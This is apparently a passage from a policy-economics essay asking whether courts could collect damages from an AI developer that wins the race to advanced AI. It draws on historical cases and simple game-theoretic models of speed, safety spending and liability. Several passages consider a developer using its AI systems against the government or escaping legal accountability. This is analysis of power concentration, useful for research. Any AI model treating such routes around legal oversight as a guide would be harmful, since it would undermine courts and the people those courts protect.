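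Parliament was able to impose terms on the Company even though it had an army. In 1767, the Company agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year in place of any government claim to the revenues of Bengal. Within three years, wars, corruption and the loss of its American tea trade to smugglers had left it unable to pay. In 1772, the prime minister, Lord North, offered it a £1.5 million bailout in return for more oversight. The directors said they would rather go without the money. Their allies in Parliament softened the terms, and North left the Company's monopoly alone, but a 1773 law required the Company to accept a governor-general.

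A second law, in 1784, put the Company under a board of six government commissioners and forbade wars of conquest. The governor-general, Warren Hastings, still made war on his own authority. Letters to India and back took about ten months, so London often learned of a war too late to stop it. The Commons impeached Hastings, but the Lords acquitted him in 1795 after a seven-year trial. The Crown took over the government of India in 1858, after a major uprising, and the Company ceased to exist in 1874.

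Parliament never had to defeat the Company's soldiers, because the Company depended on London, where it had its directors, shareholders, warehouses and customers. Its monopoly also depended on English law. In 1682, it had the Admiralty stop the ship of an unlicensed trader named Thomas Sandys. In the trial that began the next year, fifteen years after ignoring the Lords' judgment, the Company asked the court to protect its income and won.

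Distance helped the state as well. According to Srivastava, Parliament complained in the early 1800s that if the Company's wealth had not been so far away, "the very existence of such a body would be dangerous" to the stability of the state. An AI developer's data centers would probably be in the country whose courts had ruled against it. Marshals could reach them much more easily than Parliament could reach Bengal. But the developer could also use its systems against the government much more easily than the Company could have brought its army to London.

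### Standard Oil and the $29 million fine

Standard Oil was a much purer example of market dominance, the weak form of decisive advantage. At its peak it refined up to 90% of American oil, but it had no army and no claim to be a government.

In 1907, Judge Kenesaw Mountain Landis fined Standard Oil's Indiana subsidiary for taking illegal discounts from a railroad. The lawful rate was 18 cents per hundred pounds of oil, and the company had allegedly paid six. The jury convicted it on 1,462 counts, one for each railroad car (Wilgus, 1907, *The Standard Oil Fine*). Landis imposed the maximum of $20,000 on every count, for a total of $29,240,000, the largest fine any court had ever imposed.

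An appeals court threw out the fine a year later. The judges found that Landis had based it on the wealth of the parent company in New Jersey, although only the Indiana company was on trial, according to The Commoner's *The Standard Oil Trust* (1908). They also refused to count every railroad car as a separate crime. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision. Utah Digital Newspapers' *Oil Trust Will Not Pay Big Fine* reported that a new judge at the retrial limited the possible fine to $720,000, which amounts to 36 offenses instead of 1,462. In March 1909, the judge told the jury to acquit, and the government collected nothing.

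A second federal prosecution, in Tennessee, sought more than $30 million. After government lawyers had worked on it for four years, it also ended with a judge ordering a verdict of not guilty, according to Utah Digital Newspapers' *Standard Oil Wins*.

Landis had given Standard good grounds for appeal by setting the penalty high enough to hurt its parent company. Standard could also afford excellent lawyers, so there is no need to assume that it bought or frightened the judges. A judge who wanted to make an impression on a trillion-dollar AI developer might be tempted to make the same mistake, and the developer would have every reason to look for it.

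### A smaller penalty in Texas

Texas had more success with Waters-Pierce, an oil company majority-owned by Standard. In 1907, a state court found that the company had broken Texas's antitrust law, imposed penalties of $1,623,900 and cancelled its permit to do business in the state. The court also appointed a receiver for the company's property. The US Supreme Court upheld the penalties in January 1909, in *Waters-Pierce Oil Co. v. Texas (No. 1)* (1909), and upheld the receivership on the same day.

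Sources disagree about how much Texas collected. A collector's listing, *1913 Dallas Texas Waters Pierce Oil Company Billhead*, puts the payment at more than $1,718,000 with interest in April 1909. A news cable from May, in Papers Past's *Oil Trust Fines*, reported a settlement of £60,000 (then about $290,000), less than a fifth of the penalty. The larger figure fits the court's award better, but the listing is a weak source. On either account, Texas got more from a penalty of under $2 million than the federal government got from two attempts to collect about $30 million each. Texas had a receiver in place and could keep the company out of a valuable market.

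### The break-up of 1911

The federal government won its main case against Standard. President Theodore Roosevelt ordered an investigation in 1905, and the Department of Justice sued the next year with a report of about 12,000 pages on 40 years of the company's conduct, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Standard Oil v. United States* (2025). In November 1909, a court ordered the company to dissolve, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in May 1911. Standard obeyed and split into 34 companies.

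The breakup of Standard Oil is the best example here of a court overruling a dominant company, but the order was fairly easy to obey. Standard had to hand the shares of its subsidiaries to its own shareholders, who then owned the same refineries and pipelines through separate companies. Those companies' share prices rose sharply, and John D. Rockefeller, the largest shareholder, became richer. The order gave no money to the rivals whom Standard had driven out of business. A judgment that moved $50 billion from an AI developer's shareholders to its victims would give the shareholders much more reason to resist.

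Standard was also past its peak. Its share of refining had fallen below 70% by 1911, as new oil fields opened and competitors such as Texaco and Gulf grew, according to the Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil*. The court took five years to reach a final ruling, and during that time competition had already reduced some of Standard's dominance.

### Brazil, X and Starlink

Brazil's dispute with the social network X in 2024 moved much faster. Alexandre de Moraes, a Brazilian Supreme Court justice, had ordered X to block accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. X's owner, Elon Musk, called the orders censorship and refused to comply. In August, as the fines mounted, X closed its Brazilian office, which left the court with few people to threaten and little property to seize. X said it closed the office because Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal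 representative.

Moraes found other property at SpaceX, which Musk also ran and whose satellite internet service, Starlink, had more than 200,000 customers in Brazil. He treated X and SpaceX as one economic group and froze Starlink's Brazilian bank accounts. On August 30, he suspended X throughout the country, ordered internet providers to block it, and threatened fines of 50,000 reais a day for people who evaded the ban. A panel of five justices, including Moraes, unanimously upheld the suspension.

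Starlink told Brazil's telecom regulator that it would not block X until it regained access to its frozen accounts. It gave in within days, although Moraes had not released them. The regulator could have revoked Starlink's license, and without one the company could not lawfully have served its Brazilian customers.

On September 13, Moraes had the banks transfer 18.35 million reais (about $3.3 million) from the two companies to the government, including about 11 million from Starlink. He then released the accounts but kept the ban on X, because the company still had not obeyed his other orders. When a technical change briefly put X back online, he fined it another 10 million reais.

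X then blocked the accounts, named a legal representative in Brazil and paid the rest of its fines, which totaled 28.6 million reais (about $5 million). Moraes let the service return on October 8.

Because banks cooperated with the freeze, the court got most of its money before X had agreed to anything. The ban, which cut X off from more than 20 million users, got X to obey. Both measures depended on other companies following orders, and those companies did so even though Brazil's armed forces used Starlink in remote areas.

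The fines, however, equaled only about 0.01% of the $44 billion that Musk had paid for X, so the dispute provides little evidence of how hard he would have fought a ruinous judgment. X also lacked its home government's help during the dispute. The Trump administration imposed sanctions on Moraes later, in July 2025, mainly over the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro but also over his orders to American social media companies, and lifted them that December. If the US government had threatened sanctions during the dispute, Brazilian banks with business in the United States might have been slower to cooperate.

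### Argentina and its bondholders

Courts could easily enter judgments against Argentina but could hardly ever seize anything from it. In December 2001, the country stopped paying on more than $80 billion of bonds. About 93% of bondholders eventually accepted new bonds worth roughly 30 cents on the dollar, and the rest held out for full payment. The best known holdout, NML Capital, a fund owned by the American investment firm Elliott Management, had bought much of its Argentine debt at a steep discount.

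Argentina had agreed in the bond contracts that New York courts could hear disputes, so NML sued there and won one judgment after another. By 2014, Argentina owed NML about $2.5 billion.

Collecting was much harder. US law protects a foreign state's property unless the state uses it for commercial activity in the United States. An appeals court refused to let creditors take about $105 million that Argentina's central bank kept at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In October 2012, NML persuaded a court in Ghana to hold an Argentine navy training ship, the *Libertad*, and asked for $20 million to release it. That December, an international tribunal ordered Ghana to release the ship because warships are immune from seizure. The next month, Argentina's president chartered a plane for a foreign trip so that creditors could not seize the official one.

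NML's most effective argument relied on a promise in the old bonds that Argentina would rank them equally with its other foreign debt. In 2012, Judge Thomas Griesa ruled that Argentina was breaking this promise by paying the holders of the new bonds and giving the holdouts nothing. He ordered that whenever Argentina paid the new bondholders in full, it must also pay NML and the other plaintiffs the full amount they were owed, about $1.3 billion. He also barred the banks that handled the payments from helping Argentina evade the order.

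In June 2014, after the Supreme Court refused to hear its appeal, Argentina sent $539 million to the Bank of New York Mellon for the new bondholders. The bank kept the money in its account, as the order required, so Argentina missed its deadline and defaulted again, although it had been willing and able to pay those bondholders. Griesa held the country in contempt that September, but this changed nothing because no American officer could enforce the ruling in Buenos Aires.

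Argentina went without normal access to foreign lenders until Mauricio Macri became president in December 2015 and decided that borrowing abroad was worth the cost of settling. The largest holdouts accepted about 75% of what they claimed. In April 2016, Argentina sold $16.5 billion of new bonds and used $9.3 billion to pay the holdouts. NML received about $2.3 billion, more than 14 years after the original default.

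Griesa blocked Argentina from using New York's banks to pay its other bondholders until it paid the creditors who had sued, rather than seizing the money by force. A court might put similar pressure on an AI developer by forbidding banks to handle its dividends or loan repayments. But Griesa's order rested on a promise in Argentina's contracts, and accident victims have no contract with a developer. Legislators could create a similar promise by requiring developers to agree, as a condition of borrowing, not to pay lenders ahead of injured people.

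NML was also able to wait. It had specialist lawyers, its claim kept earning interest, and its investors did not need the money to pay hospital bills, as accident victims often do. Most victims would have settled or given up long before 2016, unless they could sell their claims to a fund like NML.

### Force, dependence and friends in government

The table compares the claims by what the claimants got and by three possible explanations.

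| Claim | Awarded | Collected | Who controlled force | What the defendant needed | Who in government helped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skinner | £5,000 | Nothing | The English state | Its monopoly and English customers | The House of Commons |
| The Nawab | Nothing | Nothing | The Company, in the Carnatic | Its charter and money from London | Judges who accepted that it had acted as a state |
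| Federal fine on Standard Oil | $29.2 million | Nothing | The US government | American customers and railroads | Nobody obvious; it won on legal errors |
| Texas penalty on Waters-Pierce | $1.6 million | At least about $290,000 | Texas | Permission to do business there | Nobody with power over the case |
| Brazil's fines on X | 28.6 million reais | All of it | Brazil | Brazilian users, banks and Starlink's license | Opposition politicians, who could not stop the court |
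| NML's judgments | About $2.5 billion by 2014 | About $2.3 billion in 2016 | Argentina at home, the US in New York | Foreign lenders | Its own government, until 2015 |

Armed force mattered mainly because it determined where a court could act. Nobody in London could make the Company hand back the revenues of the Carnatic, and nobody in New York could seize a government building in Buenos Aires. But having armed force did not determine which defendants paid. Argentina eventually paid billions despite having an army, while Standard paid nothing on the federal fine even though it had none.

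Dependence on others explains more. X gave in when it was losing its users, Argentina settled when it wanted to borrow, and the Company accepted Parliament's terms when it needed a loan. But dependence didn't determine how soon they would comply. Argentina did without foreign lenders for years because its leaders preferred that to paying, and its policy changed only after an election. A developer has no voters, though its shareholders might replace an executive whose defiance was costing them money.

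Skinner's case shows that a company's dependence on a state matters little if the state is divided. In 1668 the East India Company relied on England for almost everything, but it still ignored a judgment it could have paid from a few hours' sales, because the House of Commons had promised to punish anyone who enforced it. An AI developer that wanted to avoid paying a judgment might therefore gain more from a few loyal legislators or a friendly president than from being able to resist the state by force.

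### How far the cases carry over to AI

These cases are a reasonable guide to collecting from a winner with the weak form of decisive advantage. Such a developer would still need banks, electricity, customers and permission to operate, much as X and Standard did. The cases suggest that a united government could collect from it, especially if the sum was modest and the court acted through banks and regulators.

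These cases are a poor guide to the strong form, because none of the defendants could have overthrown the government whose courts were trying to collect. The East India Company came closest in military strength, but its soldiers were about five months' sail from London. The defendants also all relied on human employees, whom a future developer might have replaced with obedient AI.

A developer's power could also grow faster than the Company's did. The Company took over Bengal's taxes in 1765. Parliament put it under a government board in 1784, and the Crown took over 74 years after that. Parliament could act slowly because the Company's power grew over decades. If a developer's lead over everyone else grew that much in a few years, a legislature acting at Parliament's pace would be too late.

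Famous cases also make defiance look more common than it is, because people remember the lawsuits in which a powerful defendant fought back. Large companies routinely pay judgments and settlements, but few historians write about it.

There is also a bias in the opposite direction, since some people never sue a powerful company because they expect to lose or fear what it might do to them. The Company conquered much of India, and most of the people it harmed had no lawyer in London and no chance of appearing in a law report. The Nawab had a lawyer there and a kingdom's revenues, and he still got nothing when he sued.

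Six claims are too few to show which of the three explanations matters most. Even if each explanation were either present or absent, there would be eight combinations, and these cases do not cover them all. A better test would follow every large judgment against the richest few hundred companies over several decades and record how much the company paid and how long it took. That would include the cases people forget because the defendant paid, but it would still leave out the claims that nobody dared to bring.

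## How the hope of escaping payment changes speed and care in the race

Developers choose how fast to move and how much to spend on safety long before anyone knows who will win the race or whether a court could collect from the winner. Deterrence therefore depends on what they expect. The small model below uses invented numbers to illustrate how expecting to escape payment could affect their choices.

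### A race with two chances of collection

Two equal developers compete for a prize worth V. Each decides how much to spend on speed, and its chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. If one spends $300 billion and the other $100 billion, the first has a 75% chance of winning.

Each developer also expects to do some harm through its own conduct, whether it wins or loses. L is the average damages it would owe, which is the probability of harm times the size of the award. The chance of collecting these damages is w if the developer wins and l if it loses.

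Before the cost of speed, the winner ends up with V − wL and the loser with −lL. Winning is therefore worth this much more than losing:

G = V + L(l − w)

If a developer spends s and its rival spends r, one more dollar raises the developer's chance of winning by r/(s + r)². The developer keeps spending until that increase times G equals one dollar. Equal developers spend the same amount, so r = s, the condition becomes G/(4s) = 1, and each developer spends a quarter of G on speed.

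Suppose V is $1,000 billion, L is $40 billion and l is 0.5. If the winner is easy to collect from, with w at 0.9, each developer spends $246 billion. If w is 0.5, the same as for the loser, each spends $250 billion, as it would with no liability. If w is 0.1, each spends $254 billion, because liability that falls mainly on the loser gives developers another reason to win.

Here the effect is only about 3%, because the damages are small compared with the prize. If the damages, L, were $1,000 billion, each developer would spend $150 billion when w is 0.9 and $350 billion when w is 0.1. But with damages that large, both would expect to lose money by racing and might prefer to stay out.

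Developers would also keep only part of what they saved by escaping payment. When w falls from 0.9 to 0.1 in the original example, each developer's expected payment falls from $28 billion to $12 billion, but competition leads each to spend $8 billion more on speed, which is half of the saving.

Whether liability speeds up or slows the race depends on both the winner and the loser. If the winner usually pays (w = 0.9) and the loser is judgment-proof (l = 0.1), each developer spends $242 billion, so liability slows the race slightly.

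### The larger effect is on care

Suppose a developer has an even chance of winning the race and expects to pay a share w of any damages if it wins and a share l if it loses. When it decides whether a precaution is worth the money, it multiplies the expected damages by the average of w and l. If w is 0.1 and l is 0.5, it counts only 30 cents of each dollar of expected damages.

Suppose each developer can buy four precautions, each of which prevents $10 billion of the $40 billion in expected damages. The precautions cost $2 billion, $4 billion, $6 billion and $8 billion. Society would benefit from all four, but the developer buys only those that cost less than it expects to save.

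| Chance of collecting from the winner | Each developer's spending on speed | Counted per dollar of damages | Precautions bought | Expected damages left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $246 billion | 70 cents | Three | $10 billion |
| 0.5 | $250 billion | 50 cents | Two | $20 billion |
| 0.1 | $254 billion | 30 cents | One | $30 billion |

Between the top and bottom rows, spending on speed rises by 3% while the expected harm triples. The difference in spending is a little smaller than the table shows, because precautions reduce the damages at stake. Allowing for that, spending ranges from $249 billion to $253 billion.

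The hope of escaping payment reduces care more for a developer that is already ahead. If w is 0.1 and the leader has a 90% chance of winning, the leader counts only 14 cents per dollar, while its rival counts 46 cents. So the developer whose systems are most likely to dominate the world afterward has the least financial reason to make them safe.

A law that shielded every developer equally would reduce care without changing speed. If w and l both fell to 0.1, each developer would still spend $250 billion on speed, but it would buy none of the precautions because it would count only 10 cents of each dollar of liability.

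Evidence from other industries suggests that companies behave differently when they are less likely to have to pay damages. Trout cites studies of environmental liability that found strong signs of this "judgment-proof effect." In one, Judson Boomhower found that oil and gas producers in Texas did less environmental damage after the state made them post bonds. But those producers escaped liability through bankruptcy, and nobody has comparable data on companies that became too powerful to sue.

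### If speed itself causes harm

We have assumed so far that spending on speed does not make accidents more likely. In practice, a developer that releases a system sooner has less time to test it.

Suppose each dollar spent on speed adds k dollars to the developer's own expected damages. An extra dollar then raises the chance of winning, as before, but also adds k(w + l)/2 to what the developer expects to pay. Solving for equal developers, each spends:

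V / (4 + k(3w + l))

If k is 0.16, a developer that spent $250 billion on speed would face $40 billion in expected damages, as in the first example. Each developer now spends $222 billion if w is 0.9, $231 billion if it is 0.5 and $242 billion if it is 0.1. The difference in each developer's spending between when the winner usually pays and when it usually escapes payment has grown from $8 billion to about $20 billion.

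All three figures are below $250 billion, so liability now slows the race even if the winner usually escapes payment. Each developer knows that it might lose and would then be liable for the risks it took to go faster.

Baumann and Heine, in *Innovation, Tort Law, and Competition*, studied a similar race among companies developing a new product. An earlier launch leaves less time to find hidden defects. The winner gets a monopoly and pays damages equal to the harm multiplied by a factor, which is 1 for ordinary compensation and higher for punitive damages. Companies launch later when this factor is raised and earlier when they have more competitors. They conclude that courts may need punitive damages to stop companies from launching too early.

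That remedy works only if someone collects the award. If the winner has a 10% chance of paying, tripling the damages makes it expect to pay 30 cents per dollar of harm. Ordinary damages with a 90% chance of collection would make it expect to pay 90 cents.

In the model, prices also restrain companies, independently of the courts. Buyers pay less for a product if they expect it to harm them without compensation, so a company that escapes liability loses some of the benefit through a lower price. This restraint applies only to harm that customers foresee. A large AI accident could also injure many people who never bought the product, and the risk to them does not lower its price.

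### If a catastrophe would destroy the prize

A catastrophe that left no working courts would also destroy what the developers were racing for, so they have a reason to be careful even if no one could collect a judgment from them.

Suppose a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of harm to the world and wipe out the $1,000 billion prize. By making its system one percentage point safer, the winner protects $10 billion of its expected prize and prevents $1 trillion of expected harm to others. It therefore counts about one cent of each dollar of harm, whatever w is, which gives it some reason for restraint but much less than society would want.

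Even this could disappear in a close race, according to Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In Tan's model, two players choose when to deploy a highly advanced AI. If it goes wrong, both suffer the same loss no matter who deployed it, so the loss cancels out when a player compares going first with going second.

For example, suppose deployment costs $100 billion, has an 80% chance of being safe, and would cost each player $1,000 billion if it went wrong. If the winner takes everything, each player deploys as soon as the AI is worth $125 billion. A player without a rival would wait until the AI was worth $375 billion, when the expected gain would cover its own expected loss. Someone who cared about both players would wait for $625 billion. Doubling the size of the catastrophe raises the $375 billion and $625 billion thresholds but not the $125 billion one.

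A developer that thinks it is safer than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it believes its own AI is ten percentage points less likely to cause the $1,000 billion loss, it values going first by another $100 billion. In the earlier model, the hope of escaping payment added only $16 billion to the value of winning. A developer's confidence in its own safety could therefore speed up the race more than its hope of escaping payment.

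Tan's result depends on the assumption that holding back does not make a catastrophe less likely. Fudenberg and Koh drop that assumption in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). In their model, the danger depends on how far the leading company's AI has moved ahead of safety research, so the leader can reduce it by pausing. The companies race if the risk is low, but racing forever is no longer in their interest if the risk is high enough. At levels in between, whether they race depends on what each expects the other to do.

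Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about two states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). Once the harm from losing control of AI is large enough compared with the advantage of winning, each state does better by pausing.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs the companies only their own future profits. They note that companies would find it easier to slow down together if they also bore some of society's losses. Liability could make them bear those losses if the courts and the companies survived the disaster. A developer that expected to escape payment would again consider only its own profits.

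Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much the prize for winning speeds up the race. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, with three companies racing, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A shared limit on research, set to maximize the companies' joint payoff, would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

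Gan's companies go faster than they would under the limit because each wants to beat the others to the prize and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. The contest for the prize accounts for about 65% of the extra risk, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. These figures come from a scenario rather than from data about real companies, but they suggest that making developers pay for harm would leave much of the pressure to race in place.

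### Does any published model include imperfect collection?

*Patent Races for COVID-19 Vaccines and Liability Rules* (Kim, 2020) has the closest model to this problem. Two companies divide their spending between inventing a vaccine and making it safe. The winner gets a monopoly and pays for any side effects, while the loser owes nothing. Kim also considers a rule under which the winner pays only a fraction of the damages. The rule is meant to represent governments sharing the cost, but a company would treat a 10% share of the damages the same as a 10% chance of paying them all.

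In Kim's equations, the probability of side effects is inversely proportional to the square root of the winner's chance of paying, if the company's chance of winning stays the same. Cutting the chance of paying from 90% to 10% would therefore triple the probability of side effects. It would also make winning more valuable, so both companies would spend more on trying to win.

Kim found that a larger prize makes companies spend more on safety as well as on speed, because a company that is more likely to win is also more likely to have to pay. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) get a less reassuring result for AI. In their model, companies have limited resources, so spending more on speed leaves less for safety. Adding competitors shifts resources toward speed and makes disaster more likely. Beyond a certain number of competitors, companies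 race even though they expect to be worse off if anyone succeeds. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

Which assumption suits AI better depends on what is scarce. Kim's vaccine makers can pay for extra safety work without slowing their research. An AI developer can do the same if the safety work only requires hiring more people, but not if it uses chips that capability research also needs. In 2026, developers were competing for scarce chips, so the assumption that safety work slows research looked more realistic.

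An older model addresses the problem of a powerful winner more directly. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) asked whether a windfall clause would make a race safer. They built on a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which a company can cut safety to go faster. The leader gives up more safety when its rival is closer and when losing would be worse. Sharing the prize makes losing less bad, so the leader can take more care.

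Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead on the model's scale of ability, and companies consider losing the race half as bad as a disaster. The leader then accepts a 60% risk of disaster. A promise to give away half the prize, to causes the companies value fairly highly, lowers the risk to 36%. But if everyone expects a winner to keep the promise only 30% of the time, the risk is 56%, and most of the benefit is lost. Bova and colleagues mention that a winner might gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise, but their calculations assume that the winner keeps it.

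Tan deals with collection by having the developer deposit the money in advance with an independent custodian. The developer would forfeit it by deploying a system without a safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. In the example with two players, Tan's formula requires a deposit of $2 trillion, twice what a catastrophe would cost each player. But that figure assumes the developer loses the money only if the AI goes wrong. If deploying too early always meant forfeiting the deposit, $400 billion would have the same effect. Without a deposit, and with only a 10% chance of collecting after the AI went wrong, the penalty would have to be $20 trillion.

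Tan admits that a leader might still give up its deposit to gain dominance, because the deposit doesn't reduce the value of winning.

A developer might also pay the judgment but pass the cost on to its customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that supplies AI to other businesses. Making the developer liable directly encourages it to invest in safety, but also reduces the profits that fund that investment. In one version of the model, the developer raises its fees to cover the liability, and nobody invests more in safety than before.

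| Model | What the winner may have to pay | Can it escape? |
|---|---|---|
| Kim | Damages for side effects | Partly, if it owes only a fraction |
| Baumann and Heine | Damages, multiplied by a factor | Partly, if the factor is below 1 |
| Bova and colleagues | A promised share of the prize | They mention it but do not model it |
| Tan | A deposit made before deployment | No, because a custodian holds the money |
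| Fudenberg and Koh | No damages, only its own lost profits | The question does not arise |
| Gan | No damages, only its own lost stake | The question does not arise |

The abstract by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues lists several policies, including mergers and limits on resources, but not liability. None of the models in the table gives the winner and the losers separate chances of paying, although Kim's comes close because in it the losers pay nothing.

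### Evidence that developers fear liability

Anthropic warned investors in its filing for an initial public offering that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). The risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026). Anthropic also said that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

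This list of risks shows that Anthropic's lawyers take large claims seriously, but its length is a poor measure of how worried the company's executives are. Shareholders can sue a company that fails to disclose an important risk, so lawyers have good reason to list even unlikely ones.

Money that a company has paid or set aside is better evidence, because companies don't usually plan for judgments they expect to ignore. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors rather than risk a much larger award. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought insurance of up to $300 million against new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. It also reported that OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money for claims.

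OpenAI also has reason to worry about government claims. In June 2026, days after it filed confidentially for its own public offering, 42 state attorneys general were investigating it over user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*).

Reserves for lawsuits reveal less about what a developer expects to pay for future harm. American accounting rules require a company to record a loss once it is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. The rules therefore cover claims over things that have already happened, such as copying books. A developer with no reserve for a future catastrophe might expect to escape payment, or might just be following the rules.

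Like Anthropic's settlement, all of this evidence comes from companies that have not yet won the race, so it shows only that they expect to pay if they lose a lawsuit soon.

### Do they expect to escape?

No leading developer has publicly predicted that it will be able to ignore a court. This is weak evidence that developers don't expect to be able to, because a company that did would have strong reasons not to say so.

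Lobbying is more revealing, but it points to a hope of escaping payment through legislation rather than by overpowering the courts. OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill to limit liability for catastrophes suggests that it thought it might otherwise have to pay, since a company that expected to overpower the courts would not need the bill. A company that expected its lobbying to succeed would still count less of the harm when deciding how careful to be. Because the bill would have protected both winners and losers, the model implies that it would have reduced care without making the race faster.

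Low insurance coverage is also hard to interpret. Trout points out that a company has no reason to insure against damages it will never pay. But the developers seem to have low coverage mainly because insurers will not sell them enough, and a company that tries to buy more presumably thinks it might need it.

The clearest evidence is about the value of winning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The company's main plan was to use AI to improve its AI, and it said it would fall behind its rivals if this failed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same pressure across the industry, where a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors. A developer could behave this way even if it expected to pay for any harm,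 so its speed alone is not a sign that it hopes to escape payment.

Anthropic's finances also show how a company with enormous resources could become judgment-proof by losing the race. Before the public offering, it had $131 billion on hand and about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, according to Mowshowitz. Suppose it fell behind, lost its revenue, and had to divide the $131 billion between those suppliers and accident victims who were owed $40 billion. If all of them ranked equally, each would get about 16 cents per dollar owed. This is a pessimistic case, since suppliers could resell much of the computing power, which would reduce their claims.

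With l at 0.16, if the winner paid 90% of the time, each developer would count 53 cents per dollar of damages and spend about $243 billion on speed. If the winner paid only 10% of the time, each would count 13 cents and spend about $251 billion. The chance of escaping payment would then barely make the race faster than it would be without liability, but neither the winner nor the loser would have much reason to be careful.

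Internal forecasts would be better evidence than any of this. If they showed that a developer planned to set aside money for accidents at first but none for the period after it expected to pull ahead, that would suggest it hoped to escape payment. Victims' lawyers could request these forecasts in a lawsuit if they sued while the developer still had to hand them over.
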